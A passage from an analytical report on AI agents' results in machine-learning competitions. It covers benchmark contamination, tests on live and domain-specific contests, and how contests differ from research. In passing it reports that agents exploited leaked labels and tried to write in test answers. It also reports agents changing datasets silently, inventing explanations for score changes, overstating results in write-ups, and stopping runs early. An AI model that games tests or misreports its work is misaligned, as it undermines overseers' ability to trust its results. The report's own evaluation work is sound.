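Their second test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's results on the same 75 contests with original and rewritten descriptions. The rewritten versions left out contest names, references to Kaggle and unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so a 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. This rules out a large effect, but at the top of the interval, memory triggered by the descriptions would account for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The model might also have recognised a contest from its data.

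Chan and colleagues also compared medal-winning code with the top 50 public notebooks for each contest. They treated a similarity above 60% as grounds for disqualification and found no plagiarism. When they tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's system repeatedly blocked the model's output for reciting existing text, which may have been contest solutions or just common code. The researchers explicitly gave no assurance about later models.

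Brilliantov and colleagues ran a larger code comparison in 2026, checking programs that Malena had produced against 1,350 human solutions to their 30 contests. Ordinary similarity measures can miss a short program copied from part of a long notebook, so the team measured how much of the smaller file also appeared in the larger one. They flagged a pair only if this share and the longest matching passage were both above the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions.

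They flagged none of the 924,750 pairs. Malena's programs also overlapped with human solutions much less than human solutions overlapped with each other. At the 99th percentile, two human solutions shared 45.3% of the smaller file, while a human solution and one of Malena's programs shared 2.0%. However, most pairs were solutions to different contests, where nobody would expect copying, so the check was less exhaustive than the number of pairs suggests. A second check compared numerical representations of the code within the same contest and also found no unusual group of close matches.

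These checks are good evidence against copied code, but they cannot detect a remembered idea. A model that recalls "use this network at high resolution, then pseudo-label the test images" can write entirely new code to do it. In a contest on diagnosing eye disease from photographs, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 separately used a form of pseudo-labelling based on an ensemble's predicted probabilities. Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as independent rediscovery. It could also be general knowledge or a memory of what worked in that contest, and it is impossible to tell which from the code alone.

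Their behavioural argument is better. If GLM 5.2 had memorised complete solutions, it should have been able to write one in a chat interface, but it did much better in the coding environment with the same memory. This makes simple recall unlikely. However, the same pattern would appear if GLM 5.2 remembered the right approach but still needed a coding environment to make it work.

### Test questions in training data

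Evidence from other benchmarks shows that memorization has become a serious problem for some recent models. The November 2026 report *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test, along with the correct answers, none of which were in their input. The researchers counted only complete, exact matches.

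ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, along with their reference solutions and even a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

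The adjustment probably exaggerates how much memorisation helped on the questions it detects. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score is 3.7%, but a strong model could certainly solve more than that without having seen the problems. However, the method misses questions that a model has memorised less exactly. The gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek is more informative than either adjusted score, because it shows that contamination varies greatly between models released at about the same time.

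The report also compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3, on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks and uses hidden checks to decide whether they succeed. One task asks for a piece of music in four parts. The checks require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention this. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. During normal work, it mentioned such hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases from one attempt per task, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

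Familiarity with a task can also help a model that doesn't recall the exact solution. When the researchers tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 software tasks, it solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of versions with altered requirements or starting code. The altered tasks may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memory. The drop is still a reason to be cautious about this model's large lead over the V4 Flash preview on MLE-bench.

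None of the 20 benchmarks tested on the base models was a set of Kaggle contests. Kaggle contests are also harder to memorise usefully than short questions, because an agent has to predict thousands of labels or build a working model. The report therefore shows that newer models can contain large amounts of test material, but it doesn't show that they have used it to win medals.

### Why growing contamination steepens a trend

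The timing of contamination can shift a forecast by months. Suppose contamination added 10 percentage points to both the October 2024 medal rate of 17.1% and the February 2026 rate of 61.3%. The true rates would be 7.1% and 51.3%, and a line through their log-odds would reach 80% in late October 2026, about a month later than the uncorrected line. If contamination instead added nothing in 2024 and 10 points in 2026, the true rates would be 17.1% and 51.3%, and the line would reach 80% in late March 2027, five months later than in the first case.

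There are good reasons to expect some growth in these effects. The training data of models trained since 2024 may include MLE-bench's code, its list of leaks and the published logs of agents that exploited them. Larger models may also memorize more of that text. Stronger agents seem more likely to exploit visible labels, and newer harnesses more often include outside knowledge.

The main argument against a large effect is that most of the human solutions were already online when OpenAI trained GPT-4o and o1-preview. If training on those solutions were enough to win medals, the models should have won more. The small effect of removing disputed entries, the lack of copied code and the large benefit of a coding environment also suggest that most of the rise is real. But the direct tests of memory on MLE-bench used GPT-4o, which won medals in fewer than one in ten attempts, so they reveal little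 about agents that now win them in three out of four.

Repeating the rewording test on each new generation of models would help close this gap. If the drop in medal rate stayed near zero, forecasters could worry less about models remembering the descriptions. If the drop grew, they could subtract it from each generation's medal rate before fitting a trend line, although this would not correct for memories triggered by the data itself.

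## How results change with the choice of competitions

The medal trend is based on a benchmark of 75 contests that OpenAI selected, and agents can do much better or worse on other contests. Since 2025, several groups have run agents on contests outside the benchmark, with results ranging from the top 1% of a live leaderboard to below every human entry in the comparison.

### What MLE-bench leaves out

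Chan and colleagues chose competitions whose answers fit in a CSV file (a plain-text table), whose test data resemble the training data and whose licence permits reuse. These criteria are practical, since a program can easily grade a table of predictions, and a test set taken from the training data can replace Kaggle's own only if Kaggle's training and test data are similar.

The rules also exclude contests in which entrants submit a working program, such as an agent that plays against other agents, because there is no table of answers to grade. They exclude many forecasting contests because the test data is unlike the training data, as in the M5 contest on Walmart sales. The licence rule tends to exclude data that hospitals, banks and other owners keep private.

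None of this proves that agents would do worse on the excluded contests. To find out, researchers have to run agents elsewhere.

### The same agents graded by Kaggle

The smallest change is to keep the contests and replace the grader. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, took contests from MLE-bench Lite that still accepted late entries on Kaggle. They ran six combinations of agent and model once each, and compared the medals under MLE-bench's grading with those on the real leaderboard. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of medals in 15 contests:

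| Agent | Model | MLE-bench | Kaggle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| R&D-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 18 | 9 | 3 |

Every agent won fewer medals under Kaggle's grading than under MLE-bench's, and Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates. But agents won a Kaggle medal in nine cases, and they also won an MLE-bench medal in only three of them (last column). If MLE-bench's test sets were simply easier, they should have won one in all nine.

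Chance therefore explains part of the difference. In 21 cases, an agent won a medal under only one of the two gradings, 15 under MLE-bench's and 6 under Kaggle's. If both gradings were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The 8% figure overstates the evidence for a difference in strictness, because it assumes the 21 cases are independent, but all the agents entered the same contests.

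The average medal rate fell from 20% to 10%, a drop of 0.81 in log-odds. If this difference is real and the drop stays constant, the date when the log-odds forecast reaches 80% would move from late September 2026 to April 2027, a delay of about six and a half months.

Kulibaba and colleagues also assembled a set of 11 Kaggle contests from 2024 and 2025, with large prizes and many strong entrants. No agent won a medal in any of them. The team's agent, KompeteAI, did best. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash for six hours per contest, it beat an average of 14% of human entrants, compared with 47.6% in the older contests.

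The team chose recent contests so that people and agents would have nearly the same software and pretrained models. That removes one advantage agents have on old leaderboards. But the recent contests also had stronger competitors and problems that rewarded outside datasets and synthetic data, and the models' training data was less likely to include material about these contests.

### Eight contests still in progress

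A live contest rules out memory of the winning solutions, because nobody has published them yet. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, entered an agent in eight Kaggle contests that were still running. CoMind used OpenAI's o4-mini model, one A6000 GPU and up to 24 hours per contest. It could read the code that other competitors had shared, as human entrants do. These were its positions:

| Contest | Rank | Teams | Top |
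|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 13.2% |

Across eight contests, CoMind ranked above 92.6% of teams on average. All eight positions met Kaggle's threshold for at least a bronze medal in a contest of that size, although not every contest awards medals. On MLE-bench, CoMind's medal rate was only 36%.

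Shared code cannot explain this gap, because CoMind also had access to shared code on MLE-bench, where the researchers supplied notebooks and discussions from before each deadline. A likelier reason is that the live ranks were recorded while other teams were still working and before the private leaderboards existed. Two of the live contests had fewer than 70 teams at the time.

Shared code helped CoMind reach those positions. CoMind improved on the best public notebook in five of the eight contests. In the other three, a person could have done at least as well by submitting that notebook. The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 agent could compete on unfamiliar problems without remembering their solutions, but it does not give a medal rate that can be compared with MLE-bench's.

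### From wildlife images to children's speech

In 2026, DrivenData, a company that hosts contests with a social purpose, tested agents on three of its past contests. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex, each for 24 hours with one mid-level consumer GPU. When an agent stopped, staff told it to continue but gave it no advice on data science.

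Besides ranks, Clark reports each agent's progress towards first place. If the organisers' simple benchmark solution scores b, the winner w and the agent a, progress is

(a − b)/(w − b).

An agent that only matches the benchmark has made 0% progress, and one that matches the winner has made 100%. The table shows each agent's final choice, with its best submission for comparison:

| Contest | Model | Final rank | Percentile | Progress | Best rank |
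|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife images (573 entries) | Opus 4.5 | 51 | 91st | 45% | 20 |
| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 20 | 96th | 62% | 11 |
| Flu vaccination from tabular data (2,277) | Opus 4.5 | 251 | 89th | 93% | 251 |
| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 297 | 87th | 92% | 297 |
| Scoring children's speech (37) | Opus 4.5 | 33 | 13th | −25% | 19 |
| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 19 | 51st | 46% | 12 |

The same model with the same prompt could rank near the top of one contest and near the bottom of another. Opus 4.5's chosen entry in the speech contest was worse than the organisers' benchmark. That contest offered prizes, while the other two were for practice and probably attracted more casual entrants. The speech contest may therefore have had a harder problem, stronger competitors or both.

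Percentile and progress also rank the competitions differently. GPT-5.2 Codex beat a larger share of entrants on wildlife images than on vaccination, but its score was much closer to the winner's on vaccination. The top vaccination scores were so close together that a model almost as good as the winner's could still rank behind nearly 300 others.

Both agents placed lower because they overfit. Clark found that they often submitted a late version that did worse on the leaderboard than earlier ones. In the wildlife contest, Claude planned a five-fold cross-validation but used only one split. In the speech contest, Opus 4.5 would have placed 19th instead of 33rd if it had picked its best submission, which is still only the middle of the field.

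The agents also avoided long training runs, often refusing to start any that would take more than 15 minutes, while leading human competitors may train a model for days. The agents tended to stop early unless the prompt set a specific target score, and an impossible target worked as well as a realistic one. When DrivenData got Codex to work on the speech contest for nine days, it rose from 12th to 7th place and its progress rose from 52% to 66%. The 12th place was for its best submission from the 24-hour run, though the entry it chose from that run placed 19th.

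These tests are small, and Clark warns that one session might produce a top 2% entry and another a top 50% entry. But the faults look easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. A harness can show a model how much time remains or require proper validation, as some harnesses used on MLE-bench already do.

### Medical imaging

The lowest ranks come from *ReX-MLE*, a benchmark of 20 tasks from ten medical imaging competitions. Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) used it to test AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, mainly with GPT-5. Each agent had 24 hours per task and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Most entries ranked at the 0th percentile, and average percentiles were 9.1 for AIDE, 4.5 for ML-Master and 12.2 for R&D-Agent.

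Those percentiles do not mean what they mean on Kaggle. Kenia and colleagues compared agents only with the ten best human entries, or with all of them if there were fewer. They ranked each agent on every metric a contest used, averaged the ranks and calculated

1 − (mean rank − 1)/(number of human entries).

An agent that came 11th on every metric would score 0 when compared with ten human entries. In a contest with 200 entrants, 11th place would be at about the 95th percentile of the whole field. Comparing ReX-MLE's 12% directly with a Kaggle percentile would therefore exaggerate the difference.

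The raw scores show that most of the failures were real. One task was to outline stroke damage on brain scans. It was scored by Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. The human reference score was 0.79. With GPT-5, the three agents scored 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02, so none of them had built a working model. In two tasks on outlining tissue in microscope slides, no agent scored above 0.00.

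On four tasks, extending the run to three days raised R&D-Agent's average from 25% to 33% and ML-Master's from 0% to 14.5%, but lowered AIDE's from 16.5% to 6%. There was only one run per task, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

The agents did better on some tasks. R&D-Agent reached the 50th percentile in rating the quality of CT scans, the only task that required just a CSV file. Kenia and colleagues suggest that agents do best when the submission is that simple. If so, MLE-bench's first selection rule would favour agents, but one task is weak evidence, and R&D-Agent did slightly better on two tasks that required more complicated files.

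### AI alone against teams using AI

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and new problems. Its 17 challenges came from six industries, including insurance and healthcare. The researchers generated the data themselves and hid some of the useful information in images, documents and other files, so that standard methods applied to the main table would do badly. In October 2025, 29 teams competed for ten days and could use any AI tools.

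The researchers later ran AI systems without human help and worked out where each would have ranked:

| System | Model | Overall score | Rank among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphMind | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.458 | 10 |
| Julius AI | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.382 | 11 |
| Single prompt | GPT-5.5 | 0.415 | 11 |
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | 0.183 | 14 |

The best human team scored 0.860. Luo and colleagues conclude that AI still struggles with reasoning about specific fields and that people working with AI do better than people or AI alone. The competition supports only part of this, because it had no group of people working without AI and so cannot show that collaboration beats unaided people.

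The scoring favours the AI systems because they attempted every challenge. A team that came r-th of n on a challenge received (n + 1 − r)/n, and a team that skipped the challenge received 0. The overall score averages the six industries, so a team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the rest would score 1/6, or 0.167. The median team scored less than that, 0.156, so many teams evidently attempted only a few challenges. Claude Code's 10th place is therefore partly due to its attempting all of them. Its score of 0.458 is the better guide, since it puts the agent near the middle of the teams that entered a typical challenge.

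The time limit had the opposite effect, because Claude Code and the other two agents had ten minutes per challenge, while the people had ten days. Longer runs have helped considerably on MLE-bench, so the result is weak evidence of what Opus 4.7 could do in a day.

AgentDS also shows that a large gain in score can produce only a small gain in rank. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the score from a single prompt more than doubled, but the rank rose only from 14th to 11th because few teams scored between the two models.

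### Contamination, domain and older models

KompeteAI's older and recent contests differ in so many ways that the 34-point fall can't be attributed to any one of them. Other experiments give some idea of how much each difference matters.

Kenia and colleagues designed an experiment to study expertise, but it is also a useful test of contamination. They gave agents the first-place teams' written reports for ten medical contests in MLE-bench. With the reports, AIDE scored higher in four contests and lower in five, and it failed to produce a valid entry in the tenth with or without them. No agent matched the human reference score in any of the ten. If agents could not use a full description of the winning method, a partial memory of it probably added few medals. CoMind's ranks in live contests also suggest that contamination was not the main source of agents' success in 2025. However, more capable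 agents may be able to implement a method they remember, so neither result shows whether this is still true in 2026.

Agents' results depend on a competition's subject, but they also vary within a category as broad as medicine. ML-Master beat the human reference at detecting cancer in small images of tissue, scoring 0.990 against 0.983, where 1 is perfect. The same agents failed on three-dimensional scans, which need special file formats and a way of dividing the volume into manageable pieces. Much of the gap was in engineering, since the agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a widely used program for this work, and typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory.

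Subject knowledge can still decide the result among top competitors. *Meet the winners of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge* (Daley and Shah, 2026) describes a contest with 1,009 participants on classifying brain scans as normal or abnormal. All three winners compared the two sides of the brain, because Parkinson's disease usually begins on one side. One winner found that allowing rescaling in a processing step removed signs of the disease from the scans. That competitor trained the whole solution on a laptop in about six hours, so its advantage did not come from computing power.

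Older language models probably account for a large share of the worst results. On the stroke task, ML-Master scored 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kenia and colleagues treat the choice of language model as secondary because even 0.65 ranked only at the 25th percentile of the top ten. But it is a large improvement to go from producing no working model to getting most of the way to the human score. Luck also contributed, since the same agent reached 0.36 with GPT-5 when given three days.

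*ReX-MLE* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 but tested agents from 2025, and the best medal rates on MLE-bench have roughly doubled since then. Several of the failed imaging tasks required looking closely at the data, which agents can now do in plain coding sessions, so current agents would probably do much better on those tasks.

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in AgentDS, with ten minutes per challenge or a single prompt. CoMind is the only system here that worked alone in live contests, and its model dates from April 2025. It is still unknown how a current model would place in a live machine learning contest if it had a day or more.

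Researchers could separate the causes by testing an old model and a new one on both old and new contests. If the new model gains about as much on both, contamination is unlikely to explain the gain. If it gains mainly on contests that ended before its training cutoff, memorization is a plausible cause. Each test needs fresh contests, because the 2024 and 2025 contests that were new to KompeteAI may be in the training data of models released in 2026.

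### Human competitors now use agents

People in a live contest can adopt new tools, while the scores on an old leaderboard stay fixed. Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* describes a 2026 contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells, in which Lukyanenko's team finished 93rd of more than 6,000. Lukyanenko chose what to try, while agents, mainly Claude Code and later Codex, wrote essentially all of Lukyanenko's code and ran the experiments.

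The agents made mistakes that could have ruined the entry. Claude repeatedly tried to write in answers for the three test wells that competitors could see, although Kaggle replaces them with hidden ones for scoring. Agents also let test information leak into training, changed datasets without saying so and invented explanations for changes in the score. Lukyanenko's silver medal therefore shows what an agent achieved under expert supervision, and an agent working alone might have placed far lower.

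People who guide agents can also win competitions. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes a first-place finish in a March 2026 practice contest to predict which telephone customers would leave. A person directed GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through 850 experiments, and the winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting the win because it sells the hardware and promotes the software involved, but any well-equipped competitor could copy the method.

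When people compete with the help of agents, an agent's rank depends on whether it is compared with current or past competitors. Suppose human scores on a task follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that scores 1 beats 84% of people. A year later, a better agent scores 2, but people have begun to use agents and their average score has risen to 1, with the same spread. The better agent still beats 84% of current competitors, though it beats about 98% of those on the old leaderboard. A forecaster who looked only at live contests would see no progress, while one who looked only at the old leaderboard would miss that people had improved too.

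The old leaderboard better measures how an agent's skill has grown, but the live one is more relevant to automation because it shows whether people still improve on what an agent can do alone. If an agent working alone regularly matched the best teams of people using agents, under similar limits on time and hardware, human guidance would no longer be improving the entries.

Live percentiles are also unreliable if many entrants submit what a popular agent produces, because that agent is then competing largely against copies of itself and its rank among them depends on luck. Clark expects such entries to have little chance against the best people, who can use agents too. The top of a live leaderboard should therefore be more informative than the average percentile.

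### What a better sample would need

A better measurement would use contests that were not chosen for their suitability to agents. Researchers could commit in advance to entering every machine learning contest that several hosts open in a given year, or a random selection of them. They would also commit to reporting failures and contests they could not enter, with the reasons. Without these commitments, a team could try many contests and publish only its good results.

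Some exclusions would be hard to avoid. Clark notes that contest rules often forbid sending sensitive data to an outside company, which rules out the leading closed models. Agents that run on a host's own machines could enter, but Clark estimates that they are about a year behind the closed models. Limiting the sample to contests that allow closed models would introduce part of the same bias as MLE-bench's licence rule.

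Before each contest opened, the researchers would also need to fix the agent, its time and hardware, and how it chooses a final entry. They would then have to wait for the private leaderboard. Programming contests offer a precedent. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports a system that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human score of 498.27. The problems were new, so the system could not have been trained on them or their solutions.

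One event is not enough to establish a trend, because contests vary in difficulty. The Olympiad's gold threshold was 438.3 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026. Researchers would need about 390 machine learning contests in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the medal rate from 45% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they entered the old and new agents in the same contests. About 150 would be enough if only the new agent won a medal in 15% of contests and only the old one did in 5%. Comparing percentiles should require fewer contests than comparing medal rates, because a percentile gives more information about an agent's performance than whether it won a medal.

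Keeping an old agent in the sample would also show how human competitors were changing. If the unchanged agent fell from the 80th percentile one year to the 60th the next in similar contests, while the newest agent each year ranked at the 80th, that would suggest that human teams had improved and that new agents had kept pace. Asking entrants which AI tools they had used would then help show how much of the human teams' improvement came from agents.

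## What competition tasks leave out of research

Even a representative sample of contests would measure only the work that contests involve. Before a contest opens, the host has chosen the problem, gathered the data and decided how entries will be scored. These are some of the hardest parts of research. A high medal rate is evidence that an agent can do them only if they depend on the same ability as winning medals.

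### What the host does for competitors

| Stage | In a contest | In a research project |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The host chooses it | The researcher picks one of many, and it may have no useful answer |
| Defining success | The host fixes a metric | The researcher decides what would count as an answer |
| Obtaining data | The host collects and labels it | The researcher finds or builds data that suits the question |
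| Designing experiments | Competitors look for changes that raise the score | The researcher also tries to find out why a change works |
| Spending scarce compute | Competitors choose which models to train | The researcher also decides when small tests justify a large one |
| Judging whether a result is real | The private leaderboard settles it | The researcher looks for errors and repeats the test elsewhere |
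| Building on the result | The contest ends | The result shapes the next question |

Competitors do real research in the middle stages. One winner of the Parkinson's contest, for example, found that a routine processing step was erasing signs of the disease.

The most valuable things a competition host provides are probably a metric and hidden test data. With both, the host can settle almost any disagreement about methods by comparing two scores. A researcher often has no such score and must work out what evidence would persuade a sceptical colleague.

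### Winning a contest and inventing a method

In a contest to identify bird species in photographs, a team might start with a pretrained image network, train it on larger photographs and average the predictions of five copies. If validation accuracy rises from 90% to 94% and the private leaderboard confirms the gain, the team can win without knowing which change mattered more, or whether either would help with photographs of fish.

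Suppose a researcher wants to invent a training method that makes image networks more accurate in general. The method has to work on networks and datasets that the researcher has not tried, so one good result proves little. Testing it on three networks and four datasets, with five repeats of each combination, takes 60 training runs. The researcher needs another 60 runs without the new method for comparison, and has to tune the old method just as carefully, because otherwise the gain might come from the extra tuning.

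Small gains require more runs. Suppose accuracy varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the new method's true gain is 0.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = 2 × 0.3² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 35

runs with the method and 35 without it, on just one network and one dataset. A competitor can simply keep any change that seems to help, and loses little if it turns out to be useless.

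The researcher also has to decide how far to trust small experiments. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLS-Bench* that methods commonly help at small scale and then fail at large scale. There is also no leaderboard to show the researcher that a better method exists.

### What people do with extra time

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that are scored automatically. Agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead when both had more time. A forecaster who saw only the two-hour scores might have concluded that AI had already overtaken research engineers. Any benchmark with a single time limit, including MLE-bench, can mislead forecasters in the same way.

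RE-Bench's original results are two years old, and later models raised the record scores enough for forecasters to expect saturation in 2026 or 2027. In a newer pilot on similar work, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measured people working with AI, so it does not show whether an agent alone would still fall behind an expert over a full day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

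People may have gained more from extra time partly because they used it differently. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of code written by people and agents in seven Kaggle contests. The 430 human histories typically covered weeks of work. The agents, OpenAI's Codex and the tree-search harness MLEvolve, both ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, for up to 12 hours.

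The researchers counted an edit as a "pivot" if it changed the underlying network, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation scheme. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. The three edits after an MLEvolve pivot lowered the score about as often as they raised it. After a human pivot, improvements were somewhat more common than setbacks.

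Leading human competitors also went back to approaches they had dropped, in 9% of the versions where it was possible. Of these returns, 78% ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to. Across all its runs, Codex returned to an old approach once, and MLEvolve never did. Codex recovered well when its score fell, but it did so by adjusting its current approach.

Some of this difference comes from missing instructions. In a prompt of about a thousand tokens, Yan and colleagues told Codex, for example, to use several validation splits and to check regularly whether it was stuck on one kind of change. Repeating the prompt every half hour raised Codex's score in five of the seven contests, and the differences in the other two were within the noise. Repeating a prompt without the planning advice did not help. Even with the planning advice, Codex still divided its effort differently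 from people.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much current agents differ from people, because GPT-5.4 mini was a small model and people had far longer to revisit old ideas. But stronger models also have diminishing returns. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran four harnesses with GLM 5.2 on MLE-bench, the best solutions improved quickly for the first few hours and levelled off after about 5 to 10 hours, with most later gains coming in occasional jumps.

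### Tuning old methods and inventing new ones

Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench to reward invention and block easier ways to raise a score. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent can edit only one component of a machine learning system, such as an optimiser or a loss function. They fix shared settings such as training length and limit the model's size, so that an agent cannot raise its score by making the model bigger.

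They then test each method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and take the geometric mean of the scores, which penalises a method that works in only some settings. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40.

On each individual measure, the worst human method included scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, compared with 42.6 for the best human method on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.9 and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.8. The agents could see the complete code of the human methods, and copying the best one would have beaten their average submission, but they had been told to invent something new.

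The averages understate the agents' results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above the human methods in robotics and in optimisation and theory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in language models and deep learning. The human methods were also the strongest that the researchers could reproduce from each field, while an agent had at most 20 actions and three tests per task.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that tuning is easier for agents than invention, but their comparison supports this mainly for weaker models. When told to optimise an existing method instead of inventing one, the weaker models improved, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same. Experts who read the submissions still found few new mechanisms, and many supposed inventions combined human methods that the agents had seen.

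Agents also struggled to use limited compute well. On five language-model tasks, they normally had three full tests with a model of 345 million parameters. In a separate experiment, they could divide the compute for the first two tests as they liked, using models as small as 51 million parameters. With the same amount of training text, one test of the largest model uses about as much compute as seven tests of the smallest. Only GPT-5.4 improved with this freedom, and it used little of the available compute. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. Competitors need this skill less in contests, because they can usually test a change on the model they plan to submit.

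*NatureBench* uses published science instead. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, built 90 tasks from papers in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Methods* and other journals of the Nature family, covering subjects such as proteins and cells. An agent receives the data and the goal but not the paper's method, and has four hours to produce a better result. The researchers measure its relative gap from the published result as

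g = ±(m − m\*)/|m\*|,

where m is the agent's score and m\* is the published one. The sign is negative for measures where lower is better, so a positive gap always means an improvement.

Claude Opus 4.7 matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. The second figure understates what agents can do, because a 10% improvement is sometimes impossible. If a metric cannot exceed 1 and the published score is 0.95, a perfect score is an improvement of only 5.3%.

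However, agents could submit solutions repeatedly and see how each scored on the hidden test data. This feedback would break the rules of a Kaggle contest, and it may have raised the 47.8% figure.

Wang and colleagues also found that, across ten agents, 82.7% of successes came from general machine learning techniques such as training or tuning a standard predictor. The most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong method, at 45.1%. Agents can therefore match many published results by treating a scientific problem like a Kaggle contest. This is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues started with about 5,500 papers and kept only those with suitable data and an automatic measure of success, which most scientific questions do not have.

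Newer models did somewhat better on a subset of 40 tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues found that, with the minimal harness Malena, GLM 5.2 beat the published result on 21.7% of them and Kimi K3 on 26.7%. These figures count each agent's best solution, as measured by the hidden test scores.

The most direct test of invention is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). In it, an agent tries to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

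The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Exaggeration is harmless in a contest because the private leaderboard decides the ranking, but a false claim in research can lead other people to waste months. Someone therefore needs to check the work of an automated researcher that exaggerates.

The low scores should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. Epoch AI compared the agents with a single human success, and many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too. Fable 5's result may also reflect deliberate restrictions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Two newer models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 but did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew about it.

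### Handing over a whole project

InnovationEval still supplies the goal of a better training method. Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that new data differs from a model's training data, for a type of model that works on tables. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

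This avoids some problems with blind peer review, which others have used to test AI-written papers. Of three AI Scientist-v2 papers submitted to a 2025 workshop, one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers often disagree. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only those that are accepted.

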